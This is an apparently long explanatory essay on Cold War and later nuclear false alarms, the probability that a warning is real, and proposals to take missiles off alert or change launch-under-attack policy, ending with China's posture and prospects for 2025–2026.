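The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the missile counts, and the chip was changing some of them to twos. On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning reappeared. SAC crews started their engines again and stood down after 17 minutes. A White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that this alarm did not lead to a threat assessment conference. Brown told Carter that the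 situation was "very serious", and he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real warning.

The June alarm may also be the source of the best-known story about November 1979. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, told it in his memoirs. At three in the morning Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, since he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November, and Brzezinski dated the 
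episode to November 1979 in a 2013 interview, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*.

The documents released in 2020 fit June better than November. Odom wrote in one of them about the 3 June conference, "I monitored the call last night – eerie", so he was on the line at about the right hour. The displays that night jumped from 200 missiles to 2,020, close to the numbers Gates remembered. The alarm lasted long enough for three phone calls, whereas the November conference was over within minutes. Kimball now dates the call to 3 June.

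If he is right, the newspaper reports in November 1979 that nobody had alerted top officials may have been correct, though the Archive treated that claim as misleading in 2012. But the evidence is circumstantial. Gates may also have confused the alarms with each other, or with Odom's early-morning call in October.

### Petrov and the Oko satellites

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is more famous than any of these. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) repeats the usual version, in which "only a doubting overnight officer" prevented a Soviet launch. The officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was on duty at the command center for the Oko early-warning satellites. Podvig had almost no documents from which to reconstruct that night.

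Oko had formally entered service only nine months earlier. A computer algorithm reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, enough to trigger a "missile attack" warning. Petrov's crew found no malfunction in the equipment or software. But they could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm the launches. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

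He had other reasons to doubt the warning besides the missing visual confirmation. Although relations with the United States were tense, he thought a surprise attack unlikely. He expected a real attack to use far more than a few missiles. He also knew that the system was new and prone to false alarms.

Petrov was right, but he was probably not the only barrier to a launch. The system had apparently sent the alarm automatically up to the General Staff's central command post, ahead of his assessment. Alarms reached that post with some regularity, and Podvig finds no evidence that officers there were preparing to treat this one as real or to act on it. Even if they had believed it, only the preliminary command could have followed, because a launch order required explosions that would never have come.

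But Podvig's view that the danger has been "somewhat exaggerated" depends on the leaders following their procedure, and a lack of evidence means less when so few records exist. The military did set up a high-level commission to investigate, which suggests it took this alarm more seriously than most.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists in northern Norway launched a Black Brant XII rocket to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres, which allowed the Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula, to detect it. The warning system apparently generated an alarm.

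Accounts of what followed disagree. The news agency Interfax, citing a defense ministry source, reported that Russian missile defenses had shot down the rocket. Russia had no such defenses in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced he had used his nuclear briefcase, the Cheget, to confer with military leaders during the incident.

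Podvig thinks this very unlikely. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day. Podvig cites a 2014 message by Bruce Blair that suggests officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Even if Yeltsin did use it on the day of the launch, he and the military leaders could at most have sent the preliminary command, and no account claims that they did.

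Norway had announced the launch in advance. The alarm most likely arose because the notice never reached the radar operators, and perhaps not the early-warning command center either. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from the site. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

### What an alarm implies

How much a warning should worry a leader depends on how likely it is to be real. Let *a* be the chance of a real attack in a year, *f* the number of false satellite alarms a year, and *m* the chance that a second sensor wrongly confirms a false alarm. If the sensors never miss a real attack, the probability that a confirmed alarm is real is about *a*/(*a* + *fm*). With no second sensor, *m* is 1.

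Suppose *a* is one in 1,000 and *f* is one. A satellite alarm alone then means about a 0.1 percent chance that the attack is real. If a second sensor wrongly confirms a false alarm once in 1,000 times, alarms from both sensors raise the chance to 50 percent. In a crisis with a one in 10 chance of attack, alarms from both would mean a 99 percent chance that the attack is real.

These inputs are illustrative, but one false alarm a year is in the right range. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, or about 0.4 a year. There were four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, or roughly two a year, though one followed real Soviet training launches.

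The crisis raises the probability that a double alarm is real from 50 to 99 percent, even though the sensors are no more accurate. They would still produce a false double alarm about once in 1,000 years, but leaders who received one during the crisis would have good reason to believe it. Under the launch rule given earlier, 99 percent is about the minimum probability that would justify launching if a mistaken war is 100 times as bad as losing the missiles.

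The number of missiles also helps distinguish a real attack from a false alarm. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with a handful of missiles, while false alarms usually look small, Petrov's observation lowered the odds of a real attack about 100-fold, and would have done so even in a crisis. The November 1979 alarm didn't look small, because the test software was simulating a full attack. David Wright noted in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that the displays showed missiles aimed at command centers, bombers and ICBMs, just as planners expected.

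### When two warnings have one cause

The second sensor helps this much in the calculation only because its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If a small share of false satellite alarms instead have a cause that also produces a false radar report, the chance of wrong agreement, *m*, is roughly that share plus one in 1,000.

| Evidence | Chance the attack is real, ordinary year | Chance the attack is real, crisis |
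|---|---|---|
| Satellite alone | 0.1% | 9% |
| Both sensors, errors independent | 50% | 99% |
| Both sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 8% | 90% |
| Both sensors, 10% of false alarms shared | 1% | 50% |

If just one false alarm in 100 had a shared cause, leaders in a crisis would have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, instead of 1 percent. Leaders who did not know about it would still be 99 percent sure they were right.

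The same natural event is unlikely to cause false alarms in both satellites and radars. The lighting that triggered Oko's false alarm would not create a radar echo, and a falling rocket body does not look like a missile launch to an infrared satellite. Computers are a more likely shared cause because they can process or imitate data from both kinds of sensor. In November 1979, for example, a single test program made a whole attack appear on the screens.

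Officers exposed that error by checking the sensors directly, but the system gave them direct access to only some of the sensors. Hart and Goldwater explained that the satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data to all four main command posts. The radars that watched for ICBMs reported only to NORAD, which processed their data and passed on the results. In an ICBM attack, SAC could therefore see the satellite data for itself but had to rely on NORAD's computers for radar confirmation. The false report of 2,020 missiles on SAC's display in June 1980 came through this channel and appeared to come from those radars.

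Soviet computers produced similar false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked, without telling his superiors. The simulated Chinese attack set off an alarm that reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command center cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

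### Safeguards or luck

Hart and Goldwater denied that the June 1980 alarms had brought the United States "close to unleashing nuclear war". In their view, the electronics had failed, but people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable reaction. Defenders of the American posture still rely on this finding. A writer for the defense website Warrior Maven cites it to argue that talk of near misses is "greatly exaggerated", and stresses that no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

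The finding is too narrow to support that argument. The senators focused on June 1980, when the false data were visibly random, and mentioned the more convincing alarm of November 1979 only briefly in a list. They expected more false alarms and noted an "air of confusion" even after officers had recognized the June error. They also doubted whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began amid false data.

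The same close call can show that the safeguards worked or that disaster was near. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, has called this difficulty the "catch 22 of close calls." He criticizes the optimists. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officers might have reacted more strongly if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He also accuses officials of blaming cheap chips and careless individuals for faults in the design.

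The June 1980 failure supports Sagan's argument about the warning system's design. A single faulty chip could produce a false attack warning because NORAD's test message looked like a real warning and NORAD had no display showing what it was sending to the other command posts. But the Air Force corrected these faults. It changed the message, gave NORAD a display, and told SAC's duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. NORAD also built a separate site for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a review by the GAO, Congress's audit agency.

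The absence of a war proves little by itself. There were ten alarms, counting the seven up to 1978 and the three false ones that led to threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. If each had had a one in four chance of causing a launch, there would still have been about a 6 percent chance that all ten ended safely. How early the alarms ended is better evidence. The American ones never reached the level that involved the president, and there is no sign that Soviet or Russian leaders sent a preliminary command in 1983 or 1995.

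People did not catch every error, however. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centers an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognized the mistake, and the remaining center put its unit on alert. Officers also dismissed false alarms partly because they did not expect an attack. They would be more likely to expect one in a crisis, although the direct sensor feeds would still help them recognize a false alarm.

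Podvig thinks the Soviet Union's most important protection was probably its decision not to rely on launching before the first explosions. Odom reached a similar view about American forces within days of the June 1980 alarms. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged Brzezinski to support programs that would let the United States ride out even a very large attack and respond "at a time of our choosing", instead of within the "five or ten minutes" that NORAD could provide.

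## Proposals to take missiles off alert

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and later an analyst at the Brookings Institution in Washington, became the best-known advocate of de-alerting, or slowing launches down. He wanted to make a delay mandatory, going further than Odom, who wanted American forces to be able to wait before responding.

### Why the command systems favor a quick launch

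In October 2007 the American disarmament ambassador, Christina Rocca, denied at the United Nations that American forces were on "hair-trigger alert". In *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status*, Blair (2007) called her description of the posture "highly inaccurate". Whatever the official policy, he thought much of the decision process was nearly automatic, and he compared it to "going to war by checklist" in a passage that Lewis (2007) quotes in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*. Lewis doubted that "hair trigger" was a helpful phrase but shared Blair's concern about how the command system would perform under great stress.

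Blair argued that the pressure to launch on warning came from the number of targets planners had to destroy. He made the argument at length in *Global Zero Alert for Nuclear Forces* (1995), and excerpts in the Federation of American Scientists' *De-MIRVing Submarines Cuts the Nuclear Gordian Knot* (1998) give the main figures. American planners wanted to be able to destroy at least 70 to 90 percent of the targets in each category. The forces on daily alert would destroy only 47 percent of all targets if they rode out an attack, and 66 percent if the ICBMs launched on warning, which was still too low for the planners. Command posts and communications were also vulnerable, so a president who waited might be unable to direct the surviving forces.

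In Blair's account, Russian leaders had even less time. They would join a conference call four to six minutes after an American launch and deliberate for no more than three minutes. Podvig now disputes that Russia relied on launch on warning. Blair himself reported in 1995 that the Russians were trying to move to a system that would fire only after nuclear explosions, but he did not expect them to trust it soon.

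The American figures are better evidence of why military planners wanted the option to launch early than of what a president would do. They also depend on the choice of targets. Perhaps half the targets were Russian nuclear forces and their bases, including many silos that would be empty after a Russian attack. A government that planned to destroy less in retaliation would feel less pressure to launch early, even if it kept every missile on alert.

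### Ways to slow a launch

*Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) turned the idea into a program for both countries. Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel were physicists by training who worked on arms control at Princeton University. The article opens with the Norwegian rocket, but its proposals do not depend on the disputed story about Yeltsin's briefcase.

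The table combines their measures with others from Blair's 1995 book and from Blair's *De-alerting Strategic Forces* (2008).

| Measure | Time to reverse | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Aim missiles at the ocean | Seconds or minutes | No practical way |
| Erase wartime targets from missiles | Many hours | Joint teams in launch control centers |
| Switch off ignition in the silos | Half a day to four days | Random on-site inspections |
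| Disable launchers for truck-mobile missiles | At least a few hours | On-site inspections |
| Keep submarines at sea on low alert | 18 to 24 hours | Very difficult at sea |
| Store warheads in silos or launch tubes next to their missiles | Days to weeks | Joint monitoring of warheads and launchers |
| Remove warheads to central depots | Weeks to months | Satellites, inspections and exact warhead counts |

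The simplest measure for American ICBMs uses a switch that every Minuteman silo already has. Turning a key in the underground equipment room opens a circuit, so a launch command cannot ignite the first-stage motor. Maintenance crews do this routinely for their own safety. The launch officers, several miles away, can still monitor the missile. To reverse the change, a team has to drive to the silo, wait an hour for the plug in the entry hatch to open, and reset the switch by hand.

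Estimates of the time needed to restore the whole force vary. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) reports that Strategic Command, SAC's successor, estimated in 1994 that changing the status of 580 missiles would take four days. In 1991, crews had disabled 450 in no more than two days. Blair thought crews could restore 450 in about half a day if two teams worked on each group of ten.

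Russian specialists preferred methods that left the warheads on the missiles because, they said, Russia lacked storage for large numbers of warheads. They considered immobilizing the heavy silo lids, so that opening one would require a crane, or removing the battery that powers a missile's guidance in flight. They could also replace the pointed nose cones with flat covers that would shelter the warheads but keep the missile from flying.

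Missile submarines were harder to take off alert. About half of the American ones at sea in 1997 were already on "modified alert", and their crews needed about 18 hours to prepare for a launch. Blair and his co-authors wanted all of the submarines at sea kept at that level or lower. American crews could also remove the missiles' guidance systems and store them on board. Russian crews could not, because they had no access to the missiles from inside the submarine.

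Blair and colleagues wanted the United States to take missiles off alert first, since its forces were stronger. Russia usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol and kept most of its mobile missiles in garages, so its leaders had more reason to fear a first strike. The United States would disable all its Minuteman IIIs and remove the warheads most dangerous to Russian silos and command posts. It would still have six submarines hidden at sea with up to 576 warheads. Russia could then disable most of its missiles. They thought the two countries could complete most of these steps within a year or two.

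### What governments did

The proposals had a precedent in 1991, when the American and Soviet leaders each took missiles off alert without waiting for a treaty. On 27 September, after the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush ordered American strategic bombers off alert, and crews soon unloaded the bombers' nuclear weapons. Bush also took 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines off alert. A week later Gorbachev ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines, and confined the rail missiles to their garrisons.

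In *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Kristensen and McKinzie (2012) point out that none of these steps proved destabilizing. They also list steps by NATO, which lengthened the preparation time for its nuclear-capable fighters from minutes to weeks in 1995 and to months in 2002, and by Britain, which announced in 1998 that its submarine on patrol would need days' notice to fire.

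In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010), Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, argues that the 1991 measures prove little, because the Minuteman IIs and Poseidons were due for elimination anyway and both countries kept powerful missile forces on alert. He is right about the missiles. The bombers are a better precedent because the United States kept them in service, but it could stand them down because other forces remained ready. The British case is closer to what Blair wanted, though it involves a small force that is hard to find at sea.

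In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. The United States set its missiles to fall in the open ocean if launched by accident. This added almost nothing to the time needed for a deliberate launch, because crews could reload the wartime targets within seconds or minutes. Blair and colleagues wrote that a Russian missile launched without a programmed target would automatically return to its wartime target. Strategic Command accepted the change as "easy-to-reverse" and expected no effect on deterrence or fighting a war.

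The Pentagon resisted stronger measures. According to Blair, officials working on the 1994 posture review considered giving up launch on warning and decisively rejected the idea. In 1999 Ted Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress that many de-alerting measures were impossible to verify and that verifiable ones, such as removing warheads, would be dangerous to reverse in a crisis.

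Obama promised during his 2008 campaign to work with Russia to take missiles off "hair-trigger alert", but his 2010 posture review kept the existing alert levels. In his guidance of June 2013, he told the Pentagon to look for further ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning, since a surprise disarming attack had become much less likely. He also told it to keep the ability to launch under attack.

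### The race to re-alert

Obama's officials made the standard objection to de-alerting in 2010, that if both sides had disabled their missiles, one might attack in a crisis before the other had finished restoring its own. Critics of de-alerting compare this risk to 1914, when Germany's war plan required it to strike before Russia had finished mobilizing. Ford argues that de-alerting gives leaders more time after an alarm but may give them less time earlier in a crisis, before they feel compelled to do something that looks like preparation for an attack.

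Suppose each side has 500 disabled silo missiles with three warheads each, roughly the American Minuteman III force of 1997. One side secretly starts restoring its missiles. With two crews for every ten silos, and Blair's estimates of working and travel time, it could have 200 ready in a little over four hours. Those missiles carry 600 warheads, enough to aim one at each of 400 enemy silos and two at each of the other 100. If each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its silo, the expected number of survivors is

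400 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.2² = 84.

The attacker has used 200 missiles to destroy 416, and still has 300. Judged by silo missiles alone, striking first has paid off handsomely.

With one warhead per missile, the same 200 missiles would destroy only 160. The victim would have 340 left and the attacker 300, so the attacker would have worsened its own position. More generally, if each missile carries *w* warheads and each warhead destroys a different silo with probability *p*, one missile destroys *wp* silos on average. A first strike improves the balance only if *wp* is greater than 1, which is impossible when *w* is 1.

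American ICBMs now carry one warhead each, but many Russian ones carry several. The START II treaty would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but Russia abandoned it in 2002 after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. De-alerting would be safest with an ICBM force made up entirely of single-warhead missiles, which only the United States has.

The example also assumes that the victim does nothing for four hours. If it noticed after one hour and restored its missiles at the same rate, it would have about 100 ready when the attack came, and could launch them on warning. During a crisis, the two sides would have raced back to the posture that de-alerting was meant to end.

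Kristensen and McKinzie call the objection about a re-alerting race a "straw man", partly because today's plans include something similar. In a crisis the United States would send more submarines to sea and load its bombers, and Russia would disperse mobile missiles. Either could mistake the other's preparations for the start of an attack. Blair argued in 2008 that present forces were prone to "break-neck re-alerting" and that planners could design de-alerted forces to be more stable. This is a fair reply to the view that the current posture is calm, but it does not show that de-alerting would reduce the danger, since a country gains more from an early start when its missiles are disabled than when they are ready to launch.

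Kristensen and McKinzie's stronger argument is that even a country that put its missiles back on alert first and attacked would risk its own cities. They estimated that if all forces had been off alert in 2012, a surprise attack would still have left 88 American or 37 Russian warheads on silo missiles. Using a Defense Department computer model, they calculated that 37 warheads of 300 kilotons each could kill or injure more than 115 million people if they struck American cities.

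But a disabled missile that survives an attack cannot be used to retaliate until a crew reaches it, perhaps through fallout, and the attacker could strike again first. The 84 survivors in the example are therefore a weaker deterrent than 84 missiles on alert. Submarines at sea are a more dependable deterrent, provided they can survive until their crews are ready to launch. Relying on submarines suited the United States better than Russia, which in 2012 did not keep one on patrol continuously.

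### Verification and exposed warheads

Ford argues that verification can worsen a race to restore missiles to alert. If each side can reliably see that the other's missiles are disabled, it will also see quickly when the other begins to restore them, and may rush to do the same. Without reliable verification, each may suspect the other of secretly keeping some missiles ready and be tempted to cheat too.

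Podvig draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty. His 2006 article on accidental launch judges several existing proposals inadequate, including "transparent and verifiable de-alerting", repairing Russia's early-warning system and sharing warning data. In an earlier memo, he wrote that verification "prevents de-alerting from being effective". A related policy brief, *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, argues for unilateral action under the heading "Trust And Do Not Verify".

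A country that secretly disables some of its missiles loses little deterrence, because an attacker who cannot tell which ones are disabled cannot plan around their being unable to fire. The country is still protected against its own mistakes, even if nobody else believes it has disabled them. The political drawback is that a secret change cannot reassure Russia that American missiles are slower to launch, which was one of the main benefits Blair and his co-authors expected.

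The most thorough measures carry a further risk, because warheads stored in a few depots are easy to destroy as well as easy to count. Blair warned that a country that secretly prepared even a few weapons could threaten another's entire stockpile. Before anyone moved all warheads into depots, he wanted monitoring exact enough to account for every one, rules for re-alerting, and the participation of all five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also wanted the depots to withstand a small nuclear attack. Until then, he proposed keeping unarmed missiles in half of the 450 Minuteman silos and their warheads in the other half, so that an attacker would have almost as many targets as before.

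### Changing the decision instead

Other proposals leave the missiles ready and change what leaders plan to do with them. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who had commanded NORAD, made one of the best known in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). He observed that a president who receives a warning can make two disastrous mistakes: failing to respond to a real attack, or launching in response to a false alarm. He thought both were more likely if the president believed the only choices were to launch at once or do nothing.

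His "decide under attack" option would let the president order a response that begins a few hours later, using submarine missiles, bombers and any surviving ICBMs. If the warning proved false, the president could cancel the order. If an attack killed the president, the forces would still carry out the order, so an enemy could not escape retaliation by destroying the leadership.

Like the Soviet preliminary command, the option would let leaders act on a doubtful warning without launching anything. But the Soviet procedure required a further order, whereas Winnefeld's response would go ahead unless someone cancelled it. He acknowledged that a false warning could still lead to war if the president ordered the delayed response and then died or lost contact with the forces. He considered that combination extremely unlikely, and it probably is in peacetime. But in a crisis, a single cyberattack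 could cause both the false warning and the loss of communications.

*Prove It Before You Use It* (2023), by naval officer Johnathan Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, argues that computers now make launch under attack riskier. An attacker might insert false data into warning systems. Machine-learning tools would have few real missile attacks to learn from, and operators might trust them too much because they would correctly report "no attack" almost every day. The paper concedes that someone could forge signals in several systems and then disrupt communications to keep the president from cancelling the response, but argues that if no attack had happened, other ways of sending the cancellation would still work.

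Winnefeld would still let a president who was certain launch immediately. Falcone and his co-authors want the United States to replace "launch under attack" with "decide under attack." Their proposal would reduce the time pressure more, but if missiles remained on alert, a president could still insist on launching them early.

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, wanted the American and Russian presidents to jointly renounce launch on warning and stop practicing it. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) argued that both countries had enough forces that could survive an attack. He accepted that nobody could verify the promise at first, and compared it to the 1994 agreement on targets, which both sides trusted. Verified reductions in readiness could follow once relations improved. Common Dreams (2015), reporting a similar appeal by American and Russian generals, noted that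 there would be no race to re-alert the missiles because they would stay ready.

Ford preferred strengthening command posts and communications and expanding missile defenses, so that leaders would have less reason to fear waiting. Better command systems would help any of these plans, since a delayed response is useless if nobody can order, change or cancel it. Missile defenses are more doubtful, because they give an adversary a reason to build more missiles or launch more at once.

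### China as a test

China has gone longer than any other nuclear power without keeping its forces ready to fire. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated in 2012 that it had 240 warheads, none of them on alert, because it stored them apart from its missiles. China evidently did not think deterrence required being able to launch within minutes. A 2017 Scientific American editorial still described China as having no missiles on a hair trigger, and expressed hope that American and Russian de-alerting would persuade it not to change.

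The Pentagon's recent annual reports on the Chinese military describe China as moving the other way, toward what they call an "early warning counterstrike". The evidence includes three large new fields of missile silos, new warning satellites and radars, and exercises in launching on warning. In the December 2025 edition, the Pentagon estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos with missiles.

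This evidence is limited because it comes from a rival's intelligence services, and because satellite photographs can show a silo but not whether the missile inside carries a warhead. The Pentagon has also reported that part of the Chinese force remains at peacetime readiness, with warheads stored separately from the missiles. China could be acquiring the ability to launch on warning without having decided to rely on it, just as the United States says it has the ability but does not rely on it.

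If the Pentagon is right, both sides of the debate can claim some support. Kristensen and McKinzie had warned that keeping forces on alert against a smaller nuclear power could push it to do the same. Opponents of de-alerting can reply that China kept its warheads off alert for decades and then concluded that this was no longer safe. China's silos may matter as much as either argument, because they are fixed targets it could lose, which gives it the same reason to fire early that the United States had with its Minuteman fields. A third large force on alert would also make it harder for Washington and Moscow to de-alert together, since each would have to consider what China could do while its own missiles were disabled.

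### Prospects in 2025 and 2026

American ICBMs remain on alert. The end of New START removed the treaty framework that Dvorkin wanted to use for verification. Blair and his co-authors had relied on inspections under its predecessor, START I, which expired in 2009. Any reciprocal program that depends on inspections would now need a new agreement. A president could still act without waiting for Russia or China, either by adopting Winnefeld's option or by disabling some missiles without verification, as Podvig's argument allows.
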